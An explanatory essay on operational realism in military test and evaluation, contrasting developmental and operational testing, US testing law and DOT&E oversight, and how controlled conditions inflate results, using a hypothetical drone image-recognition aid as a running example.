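# Operational Realism in Testing: When Controlled Demonstrations Can Justify Fielding a Revised System

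## What a test has to show before a system is fielded

Operational realism is the degree to which the environment, tasks, opponents, users and support in a test match those of actual use. It matters most when someone has to decide whether to field a system, which means giving it to its ordinary users for real work. Armies make this decision about weapons, hospitals about medical devices, and software companies about every release. The people who decide rarely have a record of the system in full use, so they must judge how well its tests predict what will happen after fielding.

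Suppose an army issues its drone crews an image-recognition aid that marks vehicles in the drone's video for the operator to check. In service, the aid misses vehicles parked under trees and marks tractors as armoured vehicles, and within weeks many crews have switched it off. The developer retrains the recognition model and simplifies the display. Four trained operators then run ten trials of the new version at a site where the organisers have placed vehicles. In all ten, the aid finds the vehicle and the operator confirms it. The army must now decide whether to send the revised aid back to every crew.

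The aid's success in all ten trials is encouraging, because crews had given up on it and it now works in at least one set of conditions. But the army must decide whether to field it to hundreds of crews with ordinary training, flying over unprepared ground, and the trials are only indirect evidence of how it would perform for them. Ten trials are few even for judging its reliability at the prepared site, since a system that fails one time in ten would still succeed in all ten about a third of the time.

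It is also fair to ask how testers arrived at the count. In US weapons testing, a group of six to eight people, including representatives of the programme manager, reviews possible failures and decides which to count. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) describes these "scoring conferences" and warns that members may have interests in the result unrelated to the system's value. If the aid froze twice on the prepared site and the team restarted it and carried on, the perfect score depends on a ruling that the freezes did not matter, and a crew in the field might have ruled differently.

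A fielding decision should rest on more than a score. The army would want to know how often ordinary crews will succeed with the aid in the conditions they meet, what happens when it is wrong, and whether units can keep it running. It would also want to know whether crews do better with the aid than without it, which a test can show only by comparing the two. When the US Army tested its Longbow Apache attack helicopter, outside overseers insisted that a company flying the older model take part in the same exercises. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a review of thirteen weapon programmes by the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that the new model had 300 instances of lethality and no cases of friendly fire, compared with 75 and 34 for the old one.

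### The basic terms

Engineers run developmental tests, usually under controlled conditions, to find faults and check a system against its specification. An operational test is a field test under realistic conditions with typical users, to judge whether the system can do its intended job. Asman (1983), in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, wrote that developmental tests involve engineers and technicians in laboratory conditions, while operational tests involve regular servicemen in the field. He added that the field test should also show how much maintenance a weapon needs and what changes in tactics it requires. According to the National Research Council, developmental work includes component tests and simulation, while an operational test examines the system together with everything it has to work with, perhaps for the only time before it enters service.

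A test with real operators can still be developmental rather than operational. Department of Defense (2023) policy provides for developmental tests with "actual operators performing end-to-end scenarios in a controlled environment", partly to reduce the risk of problems in the later operational test. That description fits the four operators' ten trials on the prepared site, so the trials are developmental under the American classification, regardless of their results.

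They might even have been only controlled demonstrations. A controlled demonstration is an event arranged to show that a system can do something, under conditions its organisers choose or limit. It can look exactly like a developmental test, but the two have different purposes. A test team looking for faults will put the vehicle under the trees, because the old version failed there, while a team giving a demonstration has good reason to leave it in the open.

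The aid is also a revised system, meaning one that has been changed after earlier testing or use, whether by a repair, an upgrade, new software or a retrained model. Some of the complaints from service may no longer apply, because they describe the old version. It is also uncertain whether the aid still does everything the old version did well, since retraining can disturb behaviour that nobody meant to change.

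An operational test is supposed to establish whether a system is effective and suitable. In the US definitions, which GAO reproduces, effectiveness is the overall degree to which a system accomplishes its mission when representative personnel use it in the expected environment, taking account of tactics and the threat. Suitability is the degree to which a system can be placed satisfactorily in field use, given its reliability, maintainability, safety, compatibility with other equipment and similar factors. A system can be effective for short periods but still unsuitable. This would be true of the revised aid if it found vehicles very well but drained the control station's battery in forty minutes, and only the developer's staff knew how to reload the software after a crash.

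An operational profile is the mix of conditions and tasks that a system meets in use, with the frequency of each. A success rate is always an average over some mix, so it can change when the mix does. Suppose the aid finds 95% of vehicles in open ground and 50% of those under trees (these figures are also invented). For a unit that works in open country 80% of the time and over woodland the rest, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 86%. For a unit that spends 70% of its time over woodland, the same software finds 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.50, or about 64%. A test at a prepared site with no trees would give a rate of 95%, because all the vehicles there are in open ground.

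External validity is the extent to which a test result holds outside the conditions in which the testers obtained it. The ten trials could be a flawless record of what happened on the site and still have little external validity.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

Much of the confusion about test results comes from failing to distinguish three claims: that a system can do the task, that it meets its specification, and that typical users will succeed with it in ordinary use.

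One success is enough to show that the system can do the task, provided an observer can be sure that the aid found the vehicle itself, without hidden help from anyone. With that assurance, the ten trials provide more evidence than this claim needs. Such a demonstration can justify spending money on further development or on the more expensive tests that the other claims require.

A specification is a written statement of what the buyer ordered, normally with numbers. The aid's specification might require it to detect 90% of vehicles at up to two kilometres, by day and at dusk, with no more than one false mark in ten minutes of video. To show that the aid complies, testers have to measure it in each of those conditions, often enough to estimate a rate, on the same version that crews will receive. Most of this is developmental testing. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and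 Engineering currently describes such testing as giving feedback on "contractual technical performance" and assessing whether a system is ready for its operational test. The ten trials fall well short of this standard. If there were no tractors on the site, the trials provide no evidence on whether the aid still mistakes tractors for armour, which was half of the original complaint.

Even full compliance does not establish the third claim, because the people who write a specification cannot foresee everything that users will do to a system. The Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, was also a revised system. The US Army made more than 50 design changes after the missile's first operational test in 1993, and held that passing technical tests gave adequate assurance that it was suitable for combat. It planned no further operational test until 1998, over a year after full-rate production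 began. The Pentagon's operational test office disagreed and secured an earlier test. GAO reports that the Army's changes to the launch unit did improve its reliability. But the office had required soldiers to carry the missiles a representative distance before firing them, and some of those missiles then failed to leave the tube when the gunner pulled the trigger. The fault was in the design of a restraining pin and its wiring, and the Army redesigned the assembly. While planning the test, the office also noticed that the Army had no tactical doctrine for Javelin, so officers had no guidance on how to use it alongside other anti-tank weapons.

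The repair had succeeded, but soldiers would still have gone to war with missiles that might not fire. The fault emerged only through the ordinary activity of carrying the missiles.

To support the claim about ordinary use, a test therefore needs typical users doing the tasks in the operational profile against realistic opposition, with the maintenance and support they will have in service. Leaving any of these out can hide a problem. The C-17 transport aircraft was meant to drop large numbers of paratroopers while flying in close formation. The Air Force considered a mass drop unnecessary before the decision on full-rate production, but the test office insisted on one. The testing showed that turbulence behind the aircraft could make parachutes oscillate, partly deflate or collapse. Repeated drops from a single C-17 would not have revealed this danger, because it came from the formation.

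The same reasoning applies to the image-recognition aid. Another ninety successes on the prepared site would greatly strengthen the case that the aid works there, but would do little to show that it works for ordinary crews. A modest trial with a few ordinary crews over woodland might be better evidence of that than all ninety successes.

Programme managers object that realistic tests cost money and take time, and that users have to manage without the system in the meantime. GAO found that programme and service officials often thought the extra testing ill-advised, either because they saw no need for it or because the services lacked the resources. Some of this disagreement is about how much risk to accept, which no test can settle, and officials may reasonably accept more when the need is urgent or the system is easy to withdraw. Controlled trials are also stronger evidence when the system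 will be used under similarly controlled conditions. If the army meant to use the aid only at fixed sites, in the open, with operators trained like the four, the ten trials would be much closer to an operational test. But an urgent need does not turn evidence for one claim into evidence for another. If the army fields the aid on the strength of the ten trials, it should recognise that it is accepting a risk of unknown size.

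### Why the United States created an independent test office

Officials in Washington knew of these distinctions long before anyone enforced them. The National Research Council traces strong criticism of the Pentagon's operational testing to the late 1960s, when the armed services planned, ran and judged their own tests, often through agencies subordinate to the organisations developing the weapons. In 1971 Congress required the Pentagon to report operational test results, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to give the tests to field commands independent of the developers.

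That helped, but the auditors still had many complaints in 1983. In *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, his testimony to a Senate committee for GAO, Conahan (1983) described new avionics for the B-52 bomber that were approved for production eleven months before operational testing began. The testers had only a few of the simulators they needed to imitate enemy defences, and some of those malfunctioned. The test manager told the auditors that he could not be confident that the system would counter the threat. The Air Force deployed it anyway and planned to make any needed modifications later. For some threats, such as airborne jammers, the United States had no simulators.

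Another of Conahan's cases is closer to the image-recognition aid. In 1982 the Navy's test force evaluated the F/A-18 aircraft in the attack role, found deficiencies that included inadequate range, and recommended against approving it for service. The Navy still recommended full production, relying on its belief that the problems had been or would be corrected rather than on a test of the revised aircraft. The Pentagon's summary to Congress then left out the range limitation.

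GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), the published abstract of this testimony, states that the department was fielding major systems "with little or no knowledge of their actual performance capabilities". That is harsher than what Conahan said, which was that systems were fielded without fully demonstrating that they would meet expectations. His wording is the safer reading of his examples.

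Critics blamed conflicts of interest as much as poor equipment. Asman pointed out that the official responsible for operational testing reported to the under secretary who also oversaw weapons development. Senator William Roth, whose opening statement at the June hearing appears in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), objected that contractors' employees carried out some of the tests. These employees were often skilled technicians, which made them poor substitutes for typical soldiers, and their jobs depended on production going ahead. Roth did not think the people involved were dishonest. He said a weapon programme creates "a momentum of its own", with reputations in the Pentagon at stake as well as profits. The National Research Council later described the same pressure on programme managers, who win promotion by getting their programmes to the next stage.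 They therefore tend to see deficiencies as things to fix later, and have reason to keep unfavourable data from legislators.

Senator David Pryor proposed an office outside this chain. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* quotes him as saying that his amendment would stop "the students from writing their own exam" and then grading it. The Senate passed the amendment 91 to 5 on 14 July 1983, according to the roll-call database Voteview, and President Reagan signed the authorisation act containing it that September. The act created the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. DOT&E refers to both the director and the office, which oversaw the Longbow, Javelin and C-17 tests described above. The director is a civilian whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and may only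 advise on developmental testing.

Independent oversight did not immediately produce good tests. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined six major systems that had gone through operational testing under the new office and concluded that the results still tended to make systems look better than they were likely to prove in combat. The office's reports to Congress also tended to be too favourable. GAO had no comparable set of tests from before 1983, so it could not determine whether the office had improved testing. Nine years later, the review of thirteen programmes was much more positive, and found that DOT&E's oversight made realistic and thorough testing more likely. It also noted that DOT&E could report that a system had not been shown to be effective or suitable, but could not ensure that such a system stayed out of full production.

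## How developmental and operational test standards differ

DOT&E can only advise on developmental tests, so it matters a good deal which kind of test a service has run. For the ten trials of its image-recognition aid to count as operational, the army in the example would have to change who flew the drones, who else was on the site, which equipment the crews used and who defined success.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review of the Pentagon's test policies, notes that contractors and the government both conduct developmental tests, while the government conducts operational ones. Federal law and Pentagon policy add further differences:

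| | Developmental test | Operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find faults and measure performance against the specification | Determine whether the system is effective and suitable |
| Who runs it | The contractor, the programme office or a government test centre | A military test agency independent of the developer |
| Who operates the system | Engineers and technicians, sometimes service personnel | Typical military users, who also maintain it |
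| Hardware and software | Components, prototypes and successive software builds | Equipment representative of production, with the software and support planned for service |
| Control of conditions | Close: testers can vary one factor at a time and repeat a run | Looser: testers set the mission and the threat, and users decide how to respond |
| Contractor's role | Central, including repairs between runs | None, except for work the contractor will also do in combat |
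| Criterion of success | Measurements meet the specified values | Users accomplish the mission and can keep the system working |
| Decision served | Whether to change the design, continue or start operational testing | Whether to begin full production and field the system |

Most of these differences follow from what each kind of test is for. An engineer who wants to know why the aid misses vehicles at dusk will have a crew fly the same route past the same vehicle several times, changing only the light. In an operational test, the crew chooses its own route, and the light, the trees and the operator's tiredness all change together. If the crew misses a vehicle, the testers may be unable to say why. Operational tests are therefore poor at diagnosing faults, but they can reveal problems that arise only when several conditions combine.

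Operational testers still work to a strict plan. The Defense Acquisition University guide *Operational Testing* reproduces an instruction that required them to complete every element of an approved plan and normally to get DOT&E's agreement to change it. If they lost data the plan called for, the test was incomplete unless DOT&E waived the requirement. GAO notes that a newer instruction has superseded the provisions on operational testing, so some details may have changed.

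The same instruction defines "representative of production." For hardware, the parts, tools and manufacturing processes should be those intended for full-rate production, because a hand-built prototype may not behave like one from the assembly line. For software, typical users should do operational tasks on the computers and networks they will have in service, with the manuals, training and help desk in place. The aid's crews would therefore need the army's ordinary control stations and a manual that told them how to restart the software, and they would have to work without a developer beside them.

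### The current law

Two sections of the U.S. Code contain the main rules. Section 139 defines operational test and evaluation as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" and the evaluation of its results. The test is meant to determine whether weapons, equipment, munitions or their key components are effective and suitable for combat use "by typical military users".

Congress amended section 139 in 2025 but left that definition unchanged. The amended text, in the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, gives the director access to the services' approved test plans and strategies for independent review. It also allows the director to hire staff from federally funded research centres and requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the office. A May 2025 order had cut the office's staff by about 74%, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps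 public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

Another amendment, which is harder to interpret, requires the director to ensure that operational testing "supports" the objectives of the defence acquisition system, through which the Pentagon buys weapons. This could mean only that testers should not delay programmes needlessly, but it could also encourage a director to accept a less thorough test when a programme is rushed. Congress kept the provisions that make the director and staff independent of acquisition officials and allow the director to speak to the Secretary without anyone's approval. The more natural reading is therefore that the new duty concerns how testers schedule and run tests, not their findings. Even so, a programme manager who objects to a costly test can now cite the amendment.

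The second section, 4171, was numbered 2399 until a recent reorganisation of the Code. The credits in the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* list no amendment after 2021. For a major programme, the director must approve the test plan in writing, including its funding, before operational testing begins. The director also decides how many copies of a new system the service must buy for the test, which matters because Congress requires the programme to pay for the test from the system's own budget, giving it a reason to economise.

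The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except to the extent that the Pentagon plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. A contractor that helped develop, produce or test the system also may not set the criteria for collecting data and evaluating performance, unless it worked solely on testing for the government. These rules address Senator Roth's 1983 complaint about contractors testing their own weapons.

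After the test, the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. The armed services and appropriations committees of Congress must receive exactly the same report as the Secretary. In 1982, the Pentagon left the F/A-18's limited range out of what it sent to Congress, which this rule would have prevented.

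A major weapon programme may not proceed beyond low-rate initial production, the small early run that often supplies the equipment for the test, until the operational test is complete and the committees have the director's report. The report need not be favourable. Congress anticipated that the Pentagon would sometimes put a system into use earlier, and it requires the director to report as soon as practicable after such a decision.

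The image-recognition aid would probably be too small to qualify as a major programme. The director could designate it as one, and the rules on plan approval and reporting would then apply. Otherwise the army's own test agency would decide how many aids to buy for the test, which could legally start without the director's approval.

### Meeting the specification and accomplishing the mission

Suppose the aid exactly meets its specification, detecting 90% of vehicles and making one false mark per ten minutes of video. On a two-hour patrol over country where a crew typically passes two vehicles, it will average 12 false marks and 1.8 correct ones, so about seven marks in eight will be wrong. Crews that check every mark will lose time they need for searching, and crews that stop checking will miss vehicles the aid has found. Operational testers might find that crews report no more vehicles with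 the aid than without it, and judge it ineffective even though it meets the army's specification.

A developmental test could easily miss this. If the organisers place a vehicle every five minutes along the route, the same software will make 12 false marks and about 22 correct ones in two hours, and operators will have good reason to trust it. The specification set a limit on false marks per minute, but crews care about the share of marks that are correct, which depends on how often vehicles appear.

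Specifications can also leave out equipment that the mission requires. The older instruction called for end-to-end operational tests that included all the related systems users need. For the aid, these would include the radio link the crew uses to report a vehicle. Faster recognition is of little use if the link is so slow that the vehicle has gone before anyone can act.

Now suppose the aid detects only 82% of vehicles and works only out to 1.6 kilometres. The specification required 90% at 2 kilometres, so the developer has not met the contract. But the aid could still be well worth having if crews nearly always fly within 1.5 kilometres of the ground they are searching and find only 60% of vehicles without help. The missing 400 metres would hardly matter in use, and detecting 82% would still be a large improvement.

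That argument depends on a comparison with current equipment, which the law does not require. The director must give an opinion on whether the system is effective and suitable, not whether it is better than what users already have. Under a 2017 provision in the notes to the U.S. Code, the head of a military service "may" send Congress a comparison with older equipment if the data are available without additional testing. Those data usually will not be available unless someone has planned for the comparison, as the overseers of the Longbow Apache did.

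Forgiving missed specifications is dangerous because once a system has failed to meet one, its sponsors will be tempted to say that the specification never mattered. That claim is much more credible if officials wrote down before the test which requirements the mission depends on and how much improvement over the old equipment would justify the purchase.

### What the law leaves to judgement

Congress did not define "realistic combat conditions" for operational tests in Section 139, and one definition could hardly cover both a transport aircraft and a piece of software. Congress was much more specific about live-fire testing, in which testers attack a system to see how well it protects its users. The U.S. Code calls for firing munitions that the system is likely to encounter in combat at a system loaded with all the flammables and explosives it would normally carry. The Secretary can waive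 such a test only by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0* lists factors to consider, including typical operators and maintainers, adequate representation of the threat, end-to-end testing and cyber security. The test plan must then describe the people, sites and tactics that will make the test realistic enough. In practice, therefore, officials decide how much realism is enough for each system when the director approves the plan. Deciding this before anyone has seen the results helps, because officials cannot yet drop a condition on the ground that the system failed under it.

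No test can reproduce everything about combat, so planners must decide what to omit. A reasonable rule is to omit a condition only when they have good reason to think it would not change the result. The army cannot leave out trees and tractors, since the aid has already failed on both. It will leave out real enemy fire, which would not affect what the software recognises. But an operator under fire may check marks less carefully, so the planners should at least put crews under time pressure and give them other work. The older instruction referred to conditions "simulating combat stress" for this reason.

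The law sets a low minimum here. A major weapon must complete an operational test before full production, and an assessment based "exclusively" on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as one. Read literally, that wording does not exclude a plan with a handful of live flights and thousands of simulated ones. The director again decides whether such a plan is adequate.

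The phrase "typical military users" is just as open to interpretation. A service has to field equipment to its newest crews as well as its best, so a typical crew is not necessarily an average one. Even a crew the army picks at random will stop being typical if the developer coaches it for six weeks, when other crews receive the aid with a two-day course. The maintainers matter too, since a typical unit may have its only competent technician on leave.

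Because of the exception for contractors, whether a test is realistic depends partly on the army's future plans. If the army intends to station the developer's technicians at every drone base in wartime, their presence at the test is realistic. But if it later cancels that arrangement to save money, the test results will reflect support that users no longer have.

The director has some latitude even in judging effectiveness. Until 2006, the law required the director to report only whether the testing was adequate and whether the tested items were effective and suitable. Congress then required the report to include any further information on operational capabilities that the director considers appropriate. A director can therefore report that the aid helps crews over open ground but is useless over woodland, which is more informative to an army than a pass or a failure. Outsiders now have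 less chance to examine such reasoning because the office removed its reports from public access in 2026, according to Military Times.

### Bringing realism into earlier tests

In the traditional sequence, the realistic test comes near the end, when the design is largely fixed and the first production models exist, so any fault is expensive to correct. GAO argues that programme delays usually start with optimistic plans, which the tests then expose. It accepts that problems found in testing, which programme officials often blame, can also cause delays. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability, compared with 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019.

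Integrated testing is meant to find such problems sooner. Developmental and operational testers plan together and share data, so one event can serve both. An ordinary crew might fly the aid at dusk on a realistic search mission while engineers record its detection rate. The engineers would learn whether the new model works well in low light, and the operational testers would learn whether the crew notices the marks and trusts them. If the display is confusing, the developer can change it before the army buys hundreds of the aids. GAO says this approach can reveal deficiencies early and potentially reduce the scope of the dedicated operational test at the end.

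Under the older instruction, operational testers normally had to complete, before production began, at least one operational assessment, an interim judgement of how the system was likely to perform in use. They could already base it partly on developmental results, provided that those tests "are conducted with operational realism".

In 2024 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science and technology, published a report on test and evaluation that Congress had ordered. The report called for continuous development and testing in place of a framework tied to the stages of acquisition. According to GAO's summary, it also recommended designing new programmes to be easier to test, automating more of their testing, and using checks done before a formal programme starts to avoid repeating them. A 2023 white paper from the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering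 proposed that testing begin as soon as the military identifies a mission need. The Pentagon had not put that proposal into policy or practice when GAO reported.

GAO's own review compared Pentagon policies with four practices of leading companies:

- involving testers early;
- testing in repeated cycles;
- using digital twins, which are computer models of a particular product, and digital threads, which link its design and test data;
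- collecting feedback from users throughout.

The policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices. The policies for major programmes and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, largely did not, although those two routes account for most spending on weapon systems. The instruction on operational testing said that testers should help develop a programme's acquisition strategy, but not whether they would have access to the digital models. GAO also examined documents from eight programmes and found no evidence that any had put the practices into effect. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one.

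Some of the gains from earlier testing would be mundane. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that, historically, they did not usually share findings with a programme until someone had signed the test report, so engineers might keep building on a fault that testers had already seen. The Army's test command also simulates its vehicle ranges digitally, which lets it repeat a trial far more often than on the ground and in weather that the range does not have that day. But such a simulation is only as good as its resemblance to the real vehicle and terrain, and it cannot show how a tired crew will behave.

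The main objection is that testers may lose their independence. People who spend three years helping to improve a system may find it hard to report that it does not work. They may also come to rely on data from events that the contractor ran, whereas section 4171 keeps contractors out of the required operational test. Combining testing with training and military exercises adds another risk. The Pentagon's older instruction permitted this and called it efficient, but warned that it "inherently increases the risk that a significant problem will not be discovered". Exercises serve other purposes, so a commander who is training a brigade may not send drones back over the woodland when the testers need more data.

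These are serious objections, but they do not show that developmental and operational testers must work separately. The Army already runs both kinds of test under a single command. Congress chiefly protected testers' independence from the officials and companies responsible for acquiring the system. Operational testers can share an event with engineers and still choose their own measures, keep the raw data and draw their own conclusions. To tell which shared results were evidence about ordinary use, they would need a record of which software version flew each time, who operated it and whether the developer's staff intervened.

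They would also need to keep a final test of the finished system, even if it is shorter. Integrated testing usually involves a system that is still changing, so the early results describe versions that no crew will receive. GAO envisages a smaller dedicated test, which is compatible with this. A November 2025 memorandum from the Secretary of Defense is less clearly compatible, since it orders the department to reduce test oversight as well as streamline requirements. GAO had finished its draft by then and did not assess the changes. If a service skips the final test because earlier tests were realistic, the first ordinary crews to use the finished version without help may be the ones who depend on it in combat.

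## How controlled conditions change the measured result

A service that wants to rely on earlier tests has to know how their conditions differed from those in actual use and how the differences affected the score. A controlled test may include a larger share of easy conditions than users will meet. It may also make success more likely within each condition, for instance because the operator knows that a vehicle is coming. If testers kept good records, they can calculate a correction for the mix of conditions, but they have to run another test to find out how much the operator's knowledge helped.

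### Correcting for the mix of conditions

The arithmetic uses the operational profile. Let f be the share of use that takes place in a given condition and s the success rate in that condition. The expected success rate is the sum over all n conditions:

Expected success = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ

The image-recognition aid described earlier had success rates of 0.95 in open terrain and 0.50 under trees. If the 0.50 rate also applies to all other clutter, including sheds and farm machinery, a test that is 90% open terrain and 10% clutter yields an overall success rate of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 0.905. If 60% of actual use is in clutter, crews should expect 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.50, or 0.68, which means the failure rate rises from 9.5% in the test to 32% in use.

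Testers can make this correction only if they reported results separately for each condition, because calculating 0.68 requires the two rates behind the 0.905 average. DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report* criticizes test teams that carefully planned their trials to cover all the important conditions and then reported a single mean.

The formula also requires a success rate for every condition. Suppose 10% of use will be over snow, where nobody has flown the aid, and the rest has the mix just described. The overall rate could then be anywhere from about 0.61 (0.9 × 0.68), if the aid always fails over snow, to about 0.71, if it never does. A commander could probably accept that uncertainty. But if 40% of use is over snow, the range is about 0.41 to 0.81, and the overall rate remains largely unknown after the test.

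Analysts can also weight breakdowns to reflect the conditions a system will face in use. The National Research Council's study of American weapon reliability, *Reliability Growth* (2015), gives the example of a vehicle that crosses rough terrain in 10% of its test runs but will do so in 80% of its missions. Analysts can weight the failures that rough terrain causes as if 80% of the test had taken place there. For a fault that occurs only on rough terrain, this multiplies the estimated failure rate by eight.

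At the study's workshop, Paul Ellner of the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Agency described a vehicle whose developmental test understated the turret's share of failures, even after analysts weighted the results to match planned use. In that test, the vehicle stood still, drew power from the base and had contractor technicians as operators. Turret problems accounted for 8% of the failure rate, or 23.9% after weighting. In the operational test, soldiers drove the vehicle on its own power, and the turret's share was 60.4%.

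Relative to failures elsewhere in the vehicle, turret failures were therefore about 17 times as common in the operational test as in the developmental test. Weighting explains a factor of about 3.6 but not the remaining factor of nearly five. Movement, power supply and operators all changed together, so the figures cannot separate their effects.

### What control changes, and in which direction

A stationary vehicle on base power is under less stress than one in the field, so its measured reliability is usually higher. Ellner distinguished two reasons for this. Some faults occur in both kinds of test but less often in the controlled one, and others never occur there. A longer controlled test will give a better estimate of the shared faults, but it will not uncover faults caused by heat, dust or vibration that the site lacks. Some developmental tests have the opposite bias, because engineers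 try to make parts wear out sooner by applying more stress than users would.

Planners may test a system in a benign environment because the requirements name only a narrow set of conditions, not because they want the system to look good. Officials may keep that list short for fear that a longer one would make the test unmanageable. DOT&E objected to this practice in 2013, arguing that the services would certainly use the systems in other conditions.

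Cooperative targets also raise the score. On the army's prepared site, the vehicles stay where the organisers left them and nobody tries to hide them. In combat, a driver may park under trees, throw a net over the vehicle or move when he hears the drone. He may also learn what the aid is bad at, so its success rate could fall after fielding even if the terrain and the software stay the same. The National Research Council lists missing enemy systems and countermeasures among the likely reasons developmental tests give optimistic estimates of reliability. Enemy action can affect reliability as well as detection, because a vehicle that has to take evasive action puts more strain on its parts. Known targets can also raise the score, because the developer may have adjusted the aid to recognise those particular vehicles.

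Scripted timing makes a system look better even when the operators have not seen the script, because the organisers start each run once the drone is in position, the battery is full and the crew has finished with the previous vehicle. In use, two vehicles may appear while the crew is changing a battery, or none may appear for four hours and the operator's attention may drift. Scores from scripted runs don't measure how well the crew performs in those conditions.

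Foreknowledge of the test also changes how operators search. An operator who knows that each run contains exactly one vehicle will keep searching until he finds it and ignore any marks that appear afterwards. He will therefore miss fewer vehicles and report fewer tractors than he would on a real patrol. Foreknowledge can also make a test understate how much the aid improves on unaided searching. A crew without the aid that knows roughly where to look may find nearly every vehicle, which leaves little room for improvement. This source of error is often easy to remove because, as the National Research Council points out, operators often don't need to know the exact sequence of events.

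Expert maintenance mainly affects how often the system is available. Suppose the aid fails after 20 hours of use on average. If the developer's technician can restore it in an hour, it is available 95% of the time (20 hours out of 21). If an ordinary unit has to wait 20 hours for help, availability falls to 50%. With the success rate of 0.68 from the earlier example, a crew that needs the aid at a random moment would succeed 65% of the time in the first case and 34% in the second. A technician who tunes the equipment before each run may also prevent failures that would have counted against it. DOT&E's report for 2007 attributed poor reliability partly to developers not understanding how users would operate and maintain their systems.

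Testing a system in isolation hides faults in its connections to other systems. Developmental testers often simulate functions that are unfinished or belong to other equipment, and the National Research Council suggests that this may be why interface problems tend to appear first in operational tests. Software is especially prone to these problems. According to DOT&E's 2008 report, developers too often tried to show that their product could work under one set of circumstances, and paid too little attention to old data, links with other systems and the network. Some assumed that new military software would behave as it did on the internet, but in service it had to work over satellite links, with heavy encryption and comparatively little bandwidth for users.

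The Defense Science Board (2008) found a similar habit in parts of the Navy, where testers tended to demonstrate what was new and assume that older technology still worked. For example, they would test a torpedo in shallow water but not in its existing deep-water mode. Testing a system in isolation usually overstates its performance, but it can also understate it. If crews in the field had a second sensor to show them where to point the drone, testing the aid alone would give too low a figure.

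A short test gives failures less time to occur. The reliability threshold for the core systems of the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship, reproduced in DOT&E's *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation* (2016), was a 0.80 probability of completing a 30-day mission without failure. A much worse ship, whose systems failed every ten days on average at a constant rate, would still complete a one-day trial without failure about 90% of the time, but a 30-day mission only about 5% of the time. Short tests can also underestimate reliability, because new users are still learning and factory faults often show up early. In DOT&E's survey of programmes for its 2013 report, 50% met their reliability thresholds in the initial operational test and 72% in follow-on tests after fielding. Those systems had also had more time for repairs, so the improvement cannot be attributed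 to learning alone.

Finally, testers can change the result after the trials are over by excluding some of the runs. Suppose the aid succeeds in 14 runs out of 20. If the scorers decide that four of the six failures were "no test" events, because of a gust of wind or an operator's slip, the success rate rises from 70% to 14 out of 16, or 87.5%. Some exclusions are proper. If the site's own power supply fails, for example, the run provides no evidence about the aid. But exclusions can bias the result because testers look for reasons to discard failed runs and seldom do the same for successful ones, so a gust that did not prevent success will probably go unnoticed.

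The scoring conferences that rule on such cases should therefore apply the same written rules to successes and failures. The National Research Council wants testers to report every failure, document a reviewable reason for excluding any from the data, and study even "no test" events for evidence about reliability. These steps don't account for flights that never took place. If the organisers postpone every flight in bad weather, the record will contain no bad-weather failures and no exclusions to review.

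### How large the gap is in practice

The most direct evidence comes from 44 major US Army systems that went through both developmental and operational tests between 1995 and 2004. The National Research Council took the comparison from an unpublished presentation by E. Seglie. The systems came from a database kept by the Army's test command. Each had to have results from both tests, not too far apart in time, that used the same measure of reliability, which was some version of the mean time between failures. For each system, the comparison plots the logarithm of the developmental figure divided by the operational one, so zero means the two agree and a positive value means the developmental test gave the higher figure. It also records whether the system met its requirement in each test.

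The study concludes that operational estimates tend to be "considerably lower" than those from late developmental tests, although it gives no average ratio. It compares each system with itself, and the tests were close together, which limits how much the design could have changed between them. Any repairs made between the tests would normally have improved the operational result, so the true effect of the conditions may be larger than the measured gap. But the sample contains only large Army programmes. Nobody varied the conditions one at a time either, so the study offers its four explanations (highly trained users, missing enemy systems, scripted events and simulated functions) as likely causes.

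This gap matters because officials use the developmental result to decide whether a system is ready for its operational test. If the requirement is 100 hours between failures and the system averages 110 in the developmental test, it appears to have a margin. If its reliability under realistic conditions is half that, it will average 55 hours and fail the operational test. Ellner advised aiming well above the requirement during development. He also saw a limit to this approach, because reliability in a developmental test cannot exceed 100%, and even a perfect score could be meaningless if the test cannot produce the faults that occur in use.

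He preferred to make developmental tests more like actual use through what he called "balanced" testing, in which the stress that builds up in each period of the test matches that of a real mission. Analysts could also adjust a developmental estimate by the gaps observed in earlier systems. The National Research Council supports both approaches and recommends a database to help estimate the gaps. But it notes that engineers keep changing the system in response to test results, so only case studies comparing the adjusted estimates with reliability in the field can show whether the adjustments work.

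In 2007 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board to find out why so many systems were failing their operational tests. The board reported in 2008 that about half of the programmes that had completed an initial operational test since 2000 were ineffective, unsuitable, or both. Suitability was the greater problem, mainly because of poor reliability. In 264 Navy test events between fiscal 1999 and May 2007, an average of 85.6% of programmes were effective but only 67.4% were suitable. DiPetto (2008), in *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results*, reported that as many as 80% of some types of equipment were unsuitable.

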